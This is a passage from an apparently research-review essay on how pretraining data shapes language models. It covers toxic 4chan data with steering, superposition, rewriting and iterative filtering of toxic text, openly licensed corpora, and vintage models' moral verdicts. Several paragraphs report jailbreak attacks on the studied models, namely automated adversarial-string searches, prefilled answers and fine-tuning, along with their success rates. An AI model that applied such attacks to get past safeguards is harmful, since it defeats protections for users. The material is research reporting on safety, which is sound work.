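| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The 4chan version started out more toxic, but every method made it less toxic than the clean version after the same treatment. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan data. It rose at higher percentages but stayed below that of the steered clean version. DPO showed a similar pattern, with toxicity lowest at 10% or 15%, depending on the prompts.

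The size of the advantage depends on how much damage to the model's general predictions a developer will accept. Strong steering raised the 4chan version's loss by 0.61 (an 84% rise in perplexity) and the clean version's by 0.28 (32%). A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 4chan version and strong steering of the clean one, since both end up with a loss of nearly 2.9. The 4chan version is then far ahead on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly behind on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The most convincing result comes from weak steering, which puts the 4chan version ahead on both benchmarks with almost no increase in loss.

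### Why a rare concept might be hard to suppress

Li and colleagues base their proposed explanation on the idea that a network represents many concepts as directions in its activation space. A network has to represent far more concepts than this space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular and some must overlap. Researchers call this *superposition*. If the directions for toxicity and some harmless concept overlap, pushing activations away from toxicity also changes how the network represents the harmless concept.

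Li and colleagues measure the overlap with what they call *entanglement*. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is

Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

For vectors of length 1, the dot product vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between them. Entanglement is therefore 0 for a feature perpendicular to all others and 1 for a feature that lies on the same line as another. We take the absolute value because features pointing in exactly opposite directions interfere as much as features pointing in the same direction.

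If the direction for toxicity has a cosine of 0.8 with a direction for medical language, moving the activations 5 units away from toxicity also moves them 4 units away from medical language. With a cosine of 0.2, the same change would move them only 1 unit away from medical language.

Some entanglement is unavoidable. When N directions share M dimensions, and N is larger than M, the highest entanglement among them is at least

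√((N − M) ÷ ((N − 1) × M))

Li and colleagues tested how a feature's frequency affects its entanglement in a tiny transformer with a four-dimensional internal state (M = 4). Its training data came from three random generators, each producing four distinct sequences, and each sequence counted as a feature (N = 12). For these values, the formula gives √(8 ÷ 44), or about 0.43. The researchers reduced the amount of data from one generator and trained ten copies of the model at each level.

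When the generator supplied little data, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply and approached the average for the other features, about 0.8. By analogy, filtered text contains few toxic examples, so a network trained on it represents toxicity along directions that mostly serve more common concepts, and suppressing toxicity damages those concepts too. Training on more toxic text would give toxicity a more separate direction, which developers could suppress with less damage to other concepts.

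The toy model is weak evidence about the language model, though. Li and colleagues calculated entanglement only in the toy model. In Olmo-1B they measured probe accuracy, which shows how well a line separates toxic statements from harmless ones, but not whether the line is free of other concepts. If it were, strong steering should have damaged the 4chan version less, but it damaged it more. One possible reason is that the same nominal strength pushes the activations further in that version. The results on toxicity hold even if the entanglement explanation is wrong.

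*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that in a small network trained on word data, how features share space depends on correlations between words as well as on their frequency. The network represented both frequent and rare words in superposition, where features share directions instead of each having its own. The 522 most frequent words were in a form that can exploit these correlations, while 4,073 rarer ones were in a form that relies on filtering out interference.

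Abuse often mentions particular groups, so a model's toxicity direction may also capture mentions of those groups. Li and colleagues listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the toxicity direction in each version of the model. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the clean version and 11 for the 4chan version, which they took as a sign that the 4chan version had a better concept of toxicity. But the clean version's list also includes "Gay", and the 4chan version's list includes "Jew" and "Jews". Steering away from such a direction might make a model avoid mentioning these groups, much as toxicity filters remove harmless text about them. The toxicity scores would not reveal this, because they measure whether a model avoids abuse, not whether it still discusses these groups.

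Side effects of this kind are common in steering. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that steering a model's tendency to refuse requests also changed other behaviour, most of all social behaviour. The simplest explanation is superposition, in which features share space in the model, but the theory of how they do so still rests mainly on toy models.

### How far the result extends

The 4chan experiment is narrower than its title, which suggests a general rule that bad data makes good models. It covers one small model, trained on about 20 billion tokens, while modern models are trained on trillions. 4chan is also much more extreme and less varied than the pages a typical filter removes, and the experiment doesn't show that keeping those pages would have the same effect. Li and colleagues didn't train a version with an equal amount of harmless forum chat, so some of the benefit might come from informal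 conversation in general.

Even the clean version was trained on some toxic text, since about 2% of C4's pages are toxic according to Mendu and colleagues' labels. The experiment therefore compares training on a little toxic text with training on a lot, and doesn't test removing all of it.

The added 4chan text improved results by less than three points on either set of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, but by much more after DPO. Commercial developers use much more of both methods, along with reinforcement learning and specific training to refuse harmful requests, which could shrink or increase the advantage.

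Li and colleagues also attacked both versions of the model with an automated search for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests with the clean version and 82% with the 4chan version. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%, respectively. The gap between the steered versions is 15 requests, which could easily be chance.

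In the closest follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, then gave them conventional instruction tuning that included examples of refusals. One model was pretrained only on safe text. The others were also trained on material derived from harmful pages, either from the start of pretraining or after 20% or 60% of it. This material followed an earlier method called Safety Pretraining. Some of it explained why the content was harmful, some turned the content into a request and a refusal, and some carried a warning marker.

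With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the *least* safe base model when asked to complete harmful requests. After instruction tuning, it was still less safe than the models that had started on the extra material partway through pretraining. Probes also separated safe from harmful text more cleanly in models trained on the material earlier. These results support the broader idea that a model benefits from learning about harm, but they don't support training a model on raw abuse, because the extra material included explanations, refusals and warnings. The models also trained on different amounts of it, although more of it didn't consistently make them safer.

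A different experiment, reported in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026), supports removing toxic text. The researchers pretrained small models on the 100-million-word corpus of BabyLM, a research competition that limits training text to roughly the number of words a child hears by the age of 13. Classifiers flagged 3.4% of the corpus's sentences as toxic or hateful, a surprising share for a collection of mostly children's books, subtitles and speech to children. The researchers measured bias by checking whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a version that reverses the stereotype.

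Deleting the flagged sentences clearly reduced this bias and slightly lowered the models' scores on tests of grammar and basic world knowledge. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences lowered the scores equally but reduced bias much less. Removing toxicity therefore reduced the bias, and having less text slightly reduced the models' ability. The competition's organisers have since released a detoxified version of the corpus, described in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026).

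These studies measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Trhlik and colleagues tested which sentences a model assigns high probability immediately after pretraining, and Li and colleagues also found that cleaner data gives a better model on that kind of measure. Sam and colleagues tested whether a model complies with harmful requests, which depends partly on whether it can recognise them. None of the three studies tested raw toxic text in a large model with full post-training, so they don't settle the practical question.

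Filtering out knowledge could also have a different effect from filtering out toxicity. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models trained without medical tokens could still learn to refuse medical questions, since they only had to detect unfamiliar material. Toxicity is harder to recognise this way because the words in an insult also appear in harmless text.

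### Harmful output from harmless text

Even a perfect toxicity filter might not be enough, because models combine what they learn. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects, some of them dangerous. A statement that a drug causes heart failure counts as safe, because patients need to know about side effects. Going from heart failure to a drug that causes it counts as harmful, because it tells someone how to hurt another person.

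The researchers trained small models from scratch and then taught them to refuse harmful requests. All the models refused when asked directly. The researchers then attacked the models in two ways. In the first, they wrote the opening of the model's answer and let the model continue. In the second, they fine-tuned the model further on harmless examples before asking.

| Training text | Harmful answers, first attack | Harmful answers, second attack |
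|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful statements rewritten with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Every mention of a dangerous effect removed | near 0% | near 0% |

The models in the first row had never seen a harmful statement, but they had learned from safe examples how to get from an effect to a drug, and from the side-effect statements which drugs were dangerous. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect solved the problem but lowered general accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Adding short safety judgements throughout the text worked better than removal or rewriting, with 7.6% and 2.2% harmful answers and no loss of accuracy.

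This world makes the harmful inference unusually easy, and it concerns dangerous information more than abusive language. But a similar pattern appears in image generation. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that 16.6% of a model's pictures were unsafe even when a classifier had approved every image in its training data. Keeping only images that four separate classifiers judged safe lowered the rate to 13.6%, and training on real photographs from the web raised it to 23.1%. The models probably combine elements of safe images into unsafe ones. A language model could similarly combine contempt learned from fiction with facts about a group learned from an encyclopedia, though these experiments don't test that.

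### Rewriting toxic text

Deleting a toxic page also deletes any facts and arguments it contains, so some researchers rewrite such pages instead. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to remove toxic content from pairs of messages in 100,000 4chan threads while keeping any useful information. The rewritten messages scored as less toxic on Perspective API than conversations the same model had invented. Even very toxic text can therefore be cleaned up by that measure, but the scores don't show how a model trained on the rewritten text would behave.

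Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, took the next step and trained models on rewritten text. Their method works as follows.

1. They fine-tune a small model on hate speech so that it favours toxic words.
2. They instruct a larger, ordinary model to rewrite each hateful statement without toxicity while keeping its meaning.
3. At every token, software compares the two models' predictions. It lowers the scores of the tokens that the toxic model favours most compared with the ordinary one. The more the predictions differ, the more tokens it penalises and the larger the penalty.
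4. They generate several versions with different amounts of randomness, and keep the one with the best average of low toxicity and similarity to the original.

To set the penalty, they turn the difference between the predictions, δ, into a number between 0 and 1:

α = ln(1 + δ) ÷ (1 + ln(1 + δ))

For example, if α is 0.1, the software penalises the top tenth of the vocabulary, within preset limits. Steps 3 and 4 are needed because an instruction to rewrite politely isn't enough by itself.

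Shao and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the rewritten statements. They then had each model write 25 short continuations of each ToxiGen prompt and calculated how often at least one of the 25 was toxic. The table also gives the perplexity of the continuations, where lower means more fluent, and accuracy on MMLU.

| Model | At least one toxic continuation | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
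| GPT2-XL | 54% → 18% | 17.5 → 21.5 | 31.8% → 30.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 59% → 16% | 7.5 → 18.4 | 40.9% → 38.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 79% → 16% | 16.7 → 22.9 | 34.1% → 32.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 59% → 13% | 10.7 → 25.0 | 39.3% → 35.1% |

Toxicity fell a lot, but the quality of the writing also fell, and the continuations became much more repetitive. In GPT2-XL, for instance, the measure of distinct word pairs dropped from 0.43 to 0.22. Repetition alone can lower this kind of toxicity score. If each of 25 independent continuations has a 2% chance of being toxic, the chance that at least one is toxic is about 40%. If all 25 are identical, the chance is only 2%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models repeating the same few safe sentences.

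The same classifier, Detoxify, also helped choose the rewritten versions and judged the final output. This probably matters less, because most of the effect came from the token penalties. In a test with GPT2-XL, rewriting by instruction alone left the toxicity figure at 48%, and adding the penalties without any selection lowered it to 26%.

A bigger limitation is that all four models had already been pretrained on ordinary web text, and the rewritten data was a specialised collection of hate speech. Shao and colleagues present rewriting as a way to clean a pretraining corpus, but fine-tuning a model on a small clean dataset is quite different from never training it on toxic text.

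Trhlik and colleagues pretrained models on a version of the BabyLM corpus in which Llama-3.3-70B had rewritten the toxic sentences. They discarded the few sentences it couldn't detoxify. The resulting models scored slightly better on grammar and world knowledge than models trained on the original corpus, but their bias fell surprisingly little, and much less than when the toxic sentences were deleted. The researchers suggest that rewriting may have brought Llama's own style and biases into the corpus.

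Another possible reason is that a good rewrite preserves the meaning of a text, including any prejudice. For example, a faithful rewrite of the invented sentence "women are useless bloody drivers" might be "women often find driving difficult". The insult is gone and a toxicity classifier wouldn't flag the sentence, but a model could still learn the same stereotype from it, now expressed in a reasonable tone. Rewriting is therefore better suited to rude text that contains useful information than to text that mainly expresses contempt.

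### Filtering again and again

Another proposal is to train a model on a filtered corpus, use that model to find harmful documents that the first filter missed, remove them and train again. Each cleaner model would produce a cleaner corpus for the next one.

The mathematical argument for this is simple. Suppose each round catches a share r of the harmful documents that remain. After n rounds, the share left is

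(1 − r)ⁿ

Even a filter that catches only half of the remaining toxic text in each round would leave about 3% of the original amount after five rounds. The process ends when the model no longer flags anything in its own training text. People could then inspect the final corpus, which is far easier than inspecting a network's parameters.

The weak point is the assumption that r stays the same. The harmful documents that survive the first round are the ones the filter is worst at detecting, and a similar filter will probably miss most of them again. If half of the harmful documents are crude and half are polite, a filter that detects only crudeness removes the crude half in the first round and nothing in later rounds.

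The filters could even get worse. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on more heavily filtered text are worse at detecting toxicity, so r might fall with each round. In the extreme case, a model trained on no abusive text can't detect it and flags nothing. The process would then have converged on a corpus that still contains harmful text, and the lack of flags would be no evidence that the corpus is clean.

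Mistakes can also accumulate over rounds of filtering. Suppose each round wrongly removes 20% of the harmless documents in one dialect but only 3% of other harmless documents. If these rates held, five rounds would leave 33% of the harmless documents in the dialect and 86% of the others. In practice, similar filters would tend to spare the same harmless documents each time, which would limit the loss. But a model that has seen less of a dialect predicts it less well, so the filter might become more likely to flag the dialect with every round.

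Developers could guard against both problems by keeping a fixed set of human-labelled documents, including polite prejudice and harmless text in several dialects, and testing every new filter on it. They could also keep using a filter trained on unfiltered text. The case for repeated filtering is so far theoretical, but a first test need not take much compute. The small models that Trhlik and colleagues used take just over 30 GPU-hours each to pretrain, so five rounds would take a little over 150.

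## Can a collection chosen in advance be large enough to train a language model?

A collection chosen in advance can be large enough for a model with a few billion parameters. The largest such collections hold about two trillion tokens, and models trained on them perform roughly as well as models trained on the same amount of web text. But recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, according to *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026). Curators who check the rights to each source have not assembled nearly that much text.

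### How much text curators have found

Three recent projects selected text mainly by copyright status. The Common Pile (Kandpal and colleagues) is mostly English, *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) covers many languages, and *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) covers only German. All three accept works in the public domain and works whose owners let anyone reuse and adapt them, even commercially.

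| Collection | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 7.6 TB from 30 sources | Research papers, patents, court decisions, government documents, code, wikis, old books, video transcripts |
| Common Corpus | 2.0 trillion tokens in six collections | Government and financial documents, old books and newspapers, research papers, code, Wikipedia, facts from Wikidata |
| German Commons | 155 billion tokens from 41 sources | 47% news (nearly all from historical newspapers), 35% books and other cultural text, 13% web text |

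An earlier attempt was ROOTS, the corpus that the BigScience research collaboration assembled for BLOOM, partly from web domains listed at its hackathons. BigScience didn't require open licences, and Langlais and colleagues class the corpus as mostly web crawl.

Even a large library collection can fall far short of the amount of text used to train a language model. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Zittrain, 2025) describes a release of 983,004 public-domain volumes that Google scanned from Harvard Library's collections. They contain 242 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 36 trillion on which Alibaba trained Qwen3.

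The web is much bigger. Common Crawl collected 2.17 billion pages from 40.4 million hosts over two weeks in September 2026, according to its *September 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). These pages total 361 TiB before compression, but much of that is markup and boilerplate, and pipelines like RefinedWeb's discard about 90% of the documents. Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2007. Large companies have apparently switched to their own crawlers, as Hall notes in *There is no posttraining data commons* (2026), while open models still depend on Common Crawl.

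The supply of text to scrape is also limited, at least for developers who respect websites' restrictions. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that websites' terms of service now restrict crawling for 45% of C4.

Whether the two trillion tokens in Common Corpus are enough depends on the size of the model and how long developers train it. Penedo and colleagues cited an estimate for GPT-3 that works out to 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, Common Corpus would be enough for a model with 100 billion parameters, but Langlais and colleagues call it large enough only for small models. Developers now use far more tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a big one. The smallest Qwen3 model has 0.6 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about 3,000 times as many as the GPT-3 ratio would give. Matching that with Common Corpus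 would take 18 passes through the collection.

### How the models compare

Kandpal and colleagues tested the quality of their text separately from its quantity by training identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on a filtered and reweighted version of the Common Pile beat the models trained on Common Corpus and two other openly licensed collections on every benchmark, and beat the one trained on the Pile on all but two.

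FineWeb, a filtered web scrape that Kandpal and colleagues treat as current best practice, still produced the best model on most benchmarks. The Common Pile's model came first on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions. It did much worse than the web-trained models on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and on PIQA, which tests practical know-how about physical objects. Other research had found that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on training text such as personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sports, and the Common Pile has little of this. The comparison was slightly unfair to the Common Pile because a lot of its text is code and none of the benchmarks involved programming.

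Any of these datasets can supply 28 billion tokens, so the experiment couldn't show whether the Common Pile is big enough. To test that, Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, called Comma. The first was trained on one trillion tokens and beat models of the same size and budget, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the benchmarks. It was particularly good at programming and again weak on HellaSwag and PIQA. The second was trained on two trillion tokens, which took about two passes over the same mixture and up to 16 over some sources. It was still competitive with Llama 2.

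These results are encouraging, but the comparison models date from 2023 and 2024. Curated text did worse than FineWeb more often than it did better. Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 18 times as much text as the second Comma model, outperformed it on most benchmarks.

Langlais and colleagues trained two much smaller models on Common Corpus and tested them in many languages. The table compares them with Google's Gemma 3 and with OLMo. MultiBLiMP tests grammar. In XStoryCloze, the model chooses which of two endings fits a story, and in XCOPA it chooses the more plausible cause or effect. Guessing would score about 0.5 on all three.

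| | Common Corpus, 350M | Gemma 3, 270M | Common Corpus, 1.2B | Gemma 3, 1B | OLMo, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBLiMP | 0.774 | 0.762 | 0.797 | 0.799 | 0.699 |
| XStoryCloze | 0.509 | 0.533 | 0.526 | 0.594 | 0.517 |
| XCOPA | 0.533 | 0.544 | 0.541 | 0.593 | 0.518 |

Langlais and colleagues describe their models as comparable to others of their size, which is fair for grammar. On the other two tests, their models are barely better than guessing, and the larger one is clearly behind Gemma. The models are matched by size and not by training budget, so we can infer less about the text from this comparison than from the Common Pile experiment. The weakness is still similar, and models trained on either collection seem to learn formal knowledge or correct language better than they learn what people ordinarily do next.

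### Filtering after choosing

Kandpal and colleagues chose their sources carefully and then filtered them anyway. They prepared each source separately, using some or all of these steps on everything except code:

| Step | What it does |
|---|---|
| Language classifier | Removes text that isn't in English |
| Quality classifier (web pages only) | Removes noisy pages, with an extremely low threshold |
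| Word-frequency model | Removes badly scanned documents, whose garbled words make them improbable |
| Two toxicity classifiers | Remove text that resembles abusive online comments |
| Pattern matching | Deletes page numbers and licence notices, and masks email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses |
| Deduplication | Removes documents that share more than 90% of their 20-word sequences |

The treatment depends on what tends to go wrong in each source. Old books often have scanning errors, while web pages are more likely to be noise. Code went through a separate quality classifier for each programming language, with a lower threshold than the one used for an earlier model.

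The toxicity classifiers came from the toolkit behind Dolma, so a curated collection can easily inherit the biases of a web filter. Langlais and colleagues had a different problem, because their old books and newspapers contain a lot of text that was acceptable when published but is now offensive. They trained a new classifier, Celadon, on two million synthetically labelled examples and used it to filter the public-domain text.

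After filtering, someone has to decide how often to train on each source. American patents are the second-largest source in the Common Pile, so a model trained on sources in proportion to their size would be trained on a great many patents. Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each source that was large enough, then raised the share of sources whose models scored well on benchmarks and lowered the share of the others. They assumed that the smallest sources were good and repeated them six times per trillion tokens.

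### Who selects, and for what

The three projects chose their sources by copyright, language and provenance, not by the values the sources express. They considered values mainly afterwards, when they filtered the text for toxicity.

Even selecting texts by copyright status takes a lot of judgement. Kandpal and colleagues rejected OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, and YouTube Commons, a set of video transcripts, because they didn't trust the licence information. Langlais and colleagues used both. Gienapp and colleagues began with the German part of Common Corpus and applied stricter rules on licensing and quality, which cut it from 112 billion tokens to 70 billion. They kept YouTube Commons, which now provides 9% of their corpus.

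KL3M, another collection, excludes works under licences that require anyone who adapts them to share the result on the same terms. Wikipedia uses such a licence, so KL3M leaves it out and consists almost entirely of government documents. A model trained on KL3M would presumably pick up a rather official view of the world, though nobody chose the licence rule for that purpose.

The people who select the data are mostly researchers at universities, companies and non-profits, sometimes with public money. The French Ministry of Culture, for example, supported the state start-up that helped build Common Corpus. In China, the state is more directly involved. IT之家's *中文互联网基础语料 4.0 发布* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, covers the fourth release of a basic corpus of Chinese internet text. The Cybersecurity Association of China compiled the corpus under the guidance of the country's internet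 regulator, with companies including Baidu, iFlytek and Zhihu. It is 120 GB, less than 2% of the size of the Common Pile. The announcement describes the data as high-quality and trustworthy but gives no criteria for either.

At least one project may be an exception. 人民网, the online arm of the *People's Daily*, reports in *主流价值语料生态联盟召开工作会* (2026) on a meeting of an alliance whose name translates roughly as the Mainstream Values Corpus Ecosystem Alliance. The alliance openly puts values in its name, and it also illustrates Jo and Gebru's worry that curation concentrates power in the curators.

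### Whose writing has an open licence

Selecting by licence favours some writers over others. Copyright applies automatically to most original writing, so a blogger who never thinks about licences is excluded. Open licences are common where an institution or movement has made them customary. Work by US federal employees is in the public domain, universities and funders often require open access, and programmers and Wikipedia's editors have long shared their work on principle. The resulting collections therefore contain a lot of writing by officials, judges, scholars and programmers in their professional capacity.

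The forum discussions in the Common Pile come from Stack Exchange, GitHub and the chat channels of Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. These are real conversations with plenty of disagreement and some etiquette, but much of the discussion is about software. In the German Commons, Wikipedia's discussion pages and reader comments from one Austrian newspaper make up less than 1% of the tokens, while historical newspapers and public-domain literature make up about 79%.

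The books also have a gap in publication dates. In the United States, those published before 1929 were out of copyright when Kandpal and colleagues collected their text. Later books appear mainly if their publishers chose open access, which is common for academic monographs and rare for novels or memoirs. The model therefore learns about the middle of the twentieth century largely from court decisions, parliamentary debates, patents and later encyclopedia articles. If a gay man was arrested in 1955, a judge's opinion on the case is in the public domain, but a memoir in which he describes the arrest is probably still in copyright. Both texts record what happened, but a model would learn very different things from them about who did wrong.

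Geography narrows the selection further. Langlais and colleagues took cultural heritage material only from institutions in the United States and the European Union, because they had to verify its copyright status. Their collection includes some text in languages such as Arabic, Bengali and Urdu, but a Bengali reader may have picked different texts from the ones a European or American library holds.

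These collections still depend heavily on availability by Jo and Gebru's standard, because the three projects gathered text that already existed and had the right legal status. Checking licences is worthwhile because it protects writers' rights, but it doesn't help include people who have published little.

Recording oral histories, as Jo and Gebru proposed, would be very hard at the necessary scale. At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech comes to about 12,000 tokens. Kandpal and colleagues transcribed over 470,000 hours of video from more than 2,000 hand-picked YouTube channels, but at that rate the transcripts would total only about 6 billion tokens. A trillion tokens would take about 83 million hours of speech. Interviews therefore can't replace a crawl, but a developer could upsample a few billion tokens of them, as Kandpal and colleagues did with their smallest sources.

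### Learning the mixture

Marin, an open project for training language models, avoids the shortage by combining other people's collections. According to Held, Marin's pipeline, Datakit, started a recent run with 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens.

1. Software removes duplicates across all the datasets, which takes out 2.13 trillion tokens. It also removes documents that contain benchmark answers, another 14 billion.
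2. One model assigns each remaining document to one of 40 topics, and another places it in one of five quality bands. This gives 200 buckets.
3. The team trains more than 1,000 small models, each on a different mixture of the buckets, and measures their benchmark scores.
4. A regression learns to predict the scores from the mixture, and the team uses it to choose the final weights.

In symbols, a mixture is a list of shares w₁, …, w₂₀₀ that add up to 1, and the regression estimates a function

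predicted score = f(w₁, …, w₂₀₀)

The team then looks for shares that give a high predicted score. Suppose one bucket contains middling forum posts about family quarrels. Its share will tend to grow if more of it raises the predicted score and shrink if it doesn't, and nobody has to judge the subject itself. If the benchmarks are about science, mathematics and code, they indirectly determine how much of everything else the model is trained on, including most of the text in which people judge each other's conduct.

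A developer could use the same method to make a deliberate choice about values, by measuring how the small models respond to moral dilemmas and including the results in the regression. Small base models may be too weak for this measure to mean much, and a good score might not last through post-training, but adding it would take only modest extra work once the small models exist.

Datakit is curated in the sense that people chose and catalogued its 152 datasets, but most of its tokens come from a handful of large datasets derived from public crawls. Marin admits datasets whose creators license them permissively or explicitly allow model training. This is a weaker test than the Common Pile's, because a licence on a dataset doesn't necessarily cover the documents in it, as Kandpal and colleagues point out about FineWeb and Dolma. Marin does let creators keep control over what they withdraw,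 because it downloads each dataset from its original source instead of republishing it. Withdrawn material disappears from later downloads, but this also means that nobody can reproduce the training data exactly.

### A written specification for the whole web

A newer method comes closer to applying an archive's collection policy to a crawl. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) replaces the usual rules and classifiers with a language model and a plain-language specification of useful training text. The model reads a web page's raw code and either turns it into clean text or discards it.

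From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, this produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM, a widely used filtering pipeline, and 1.3 times as many as the one behind Nemotron-CC. The latter is a dataset of 6.3 trillion English tokens, of which a model generated 1.9 trillion, according to NVIDIA. Liang compared models with up to 2.9 billion parameters by how well they predicted text, measured in

bits per byte = −Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ÷ number of bytes in the text

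The score is calculated per byte so that models can be compared even if they split text into tokens differently, and a lower score is better. Models trained on the newly curated text scored up to 12.9% lower than models trained on the other two datasets.

Running a large model on every page of the web would cost too much, so Liang trained a cascade of three small classifiers to imitate it and used them to build Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens. The cascade agrees with the large model on 94.6% of decisions about what to keep. High agreement is easy to reach when most pages are junk. If the large model discarded 90% of pages, a program that discarded everything would agree with it 90% of the time. On a crawl the size of Common Crawl's September release, the cascade's 5.4% disagreement with the large model would amount to about 117 million pages.

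Atlantic-CC is more than eight times the size of Common Corpus and within the range Held gives for recent models. So if a written specification counts as curation, a curated collection can already be large enough.

There is a good case for counting a model's filtering as curation when the model follows a published specification. People can read and dispute the specification, just as they can an archive's collection policy. Developers can also use it to describe what to include, which they can't do with a toxicity threshold. They could ask for survivors' memoirs, court reports and arguments in which somebody changes their mind, and could tell the model to keep a page that quotes a slur in order to condemn it. Meanwhile, curated collections have begun to draw on web scrapes. Part of the Common Pile comes from 52 Common Crawl snapshots, which Kandpal and colleagues searched for Creative Commons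 notices.

That search also shows that a page doesn't always contain enough information to establish its licence or origin. A licence notice may apply to one photograph and not to the article around it, so Kandpal and colleagues checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept only those where everything had an open licence. An archivist can research where a document came from, but a language model that processes pages one at a time can usually produce only a guess. Langlais and colleagues hope that combining hand-picked domains with annotation by language models will eventually solve the licensing problem.

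A short specification also leaves most decisions to the model that applies it. "Useful" could include or exclude a rambling post about a divorce, and how the model applies the word depends on its own training data and on whoever trained it. A critic would need to read a sample of the rejected pages as well as the specification to see what the policy means in practice.

Filtering a web scrape can't supply text that nobody put online, even if developers specify perfectly what they want. The distinction between filtering a scrape and curating a collection therefore matters about as much as before for where developers get text, though it matters less for how they sort it.

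## What norms does a model learn from a collection chosen in advance?

A model trained on a chosen collection tends to pick up the norms of the writers of that collection, including norms that its developers reject. How closely it reproduces them is much less certain. The clearest evidence comes from *vintage models*, which are trained only on text published before a given date. Developers select this text regardless of the values it expresses, and researchers can compare the model's judgements with those of the period and those of today. Few have done so, and most of the work has measured what these models know.

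Four projects have published enough detail to compare. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents talkie-1930, the largest of the four, and a "modern twin" trained on FineWeb, the filtered web scrape. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) introduces Ranke-4B, a family of models with different cutoff dates. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes three small models trained on Polish text, mostly from newspapers and magazines.

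| Model | Parameters | Training text | Latest date | What its developers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 | General ability, surprise at later events |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 | General ability, knowledge of events before and after the cutoff |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | Knowledge of facts before and after the cutoff |
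| Wieszcz-XIX | 47, 107 and 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens | 1918 | Later vocabulary, spelling, prejudice |

Only Kocur measured anything close to values. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the culture of its texts and may offend people, but they didn't test this. Göttlich and colleagues write that models like Ranke-4B reproduce a period's normative judgements more reliably than modern models do when prompted, but they give no figures.

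A cutoff date is also a poor guide to how old the norms are. Digital Humanities Now's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) points out that talkie's texts come from 1930 and earlier, not only from 1930. TypewriterLM's corpus begins in 1700 and most of it dates from the nineteenth century, so it presumably contains both defences of slavery and speeches against it. This also matters to developers of modern models, because the Common Pile and Common Corpus include many old public-domain books.

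### Moral verdicts from old books

The most direct test of a vintage model's morals was a by-product of a psychology experiment. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) studied whether talking to talkie would change people's view of the past. To give participants something to discuss, they collected moral verdicts from talkie and GPT-5.5.

Yakura and colleagues took twelve questions from old opinion polls and turned each into an unfinished sentence. Eight came from Gallup, which first asked them between the 1930s and the 1960s, and four came from the General Social Survey, an American survey whose relevant questions begin in 1972. A 1936 question about whether a married woman should earn money if her husband could support her became a sentence about her taking a job that stopped after "is". The model completed each sentence with a verdict and then a reason.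 They sampled each answer 25 times and went with the side that came up most often.

The two models gave opposing answers to ten of the twelve questions, which covered subjects such as contraception, the death penalty, women in high office and gay teachers. In Talkie's answers, spanking a misbehaving child was justifiable because it prevented worse behaviour, and interracial marriage was unsuccessful because racial differences were hostile to harmony.

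The researchers deliberately picked contested subjects, so ten out of twelve is not an estimate of how much the two models disagree about morality in general. They also forced GPT-5.5 to take sides, whereas in 94 of 300 earlier samples it had commented on the question without answering. The samples were split on euthanasia and spanking, so a single verdict hides some disagreement within a model.

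The experiment shows clearly that talkie's norms differ from those of a modern model, but it provides almost no evidence that they match what people believed in 1930. On the eight Gallup questions, talkie sided with the majority in the oldest available poll five times. Random guessing would match at least five 36% of the time. The polls are also a poor measure of opinion in 1930, because Gallup took some of them decades later, and its 1962 question on abortion concerned one specific case.

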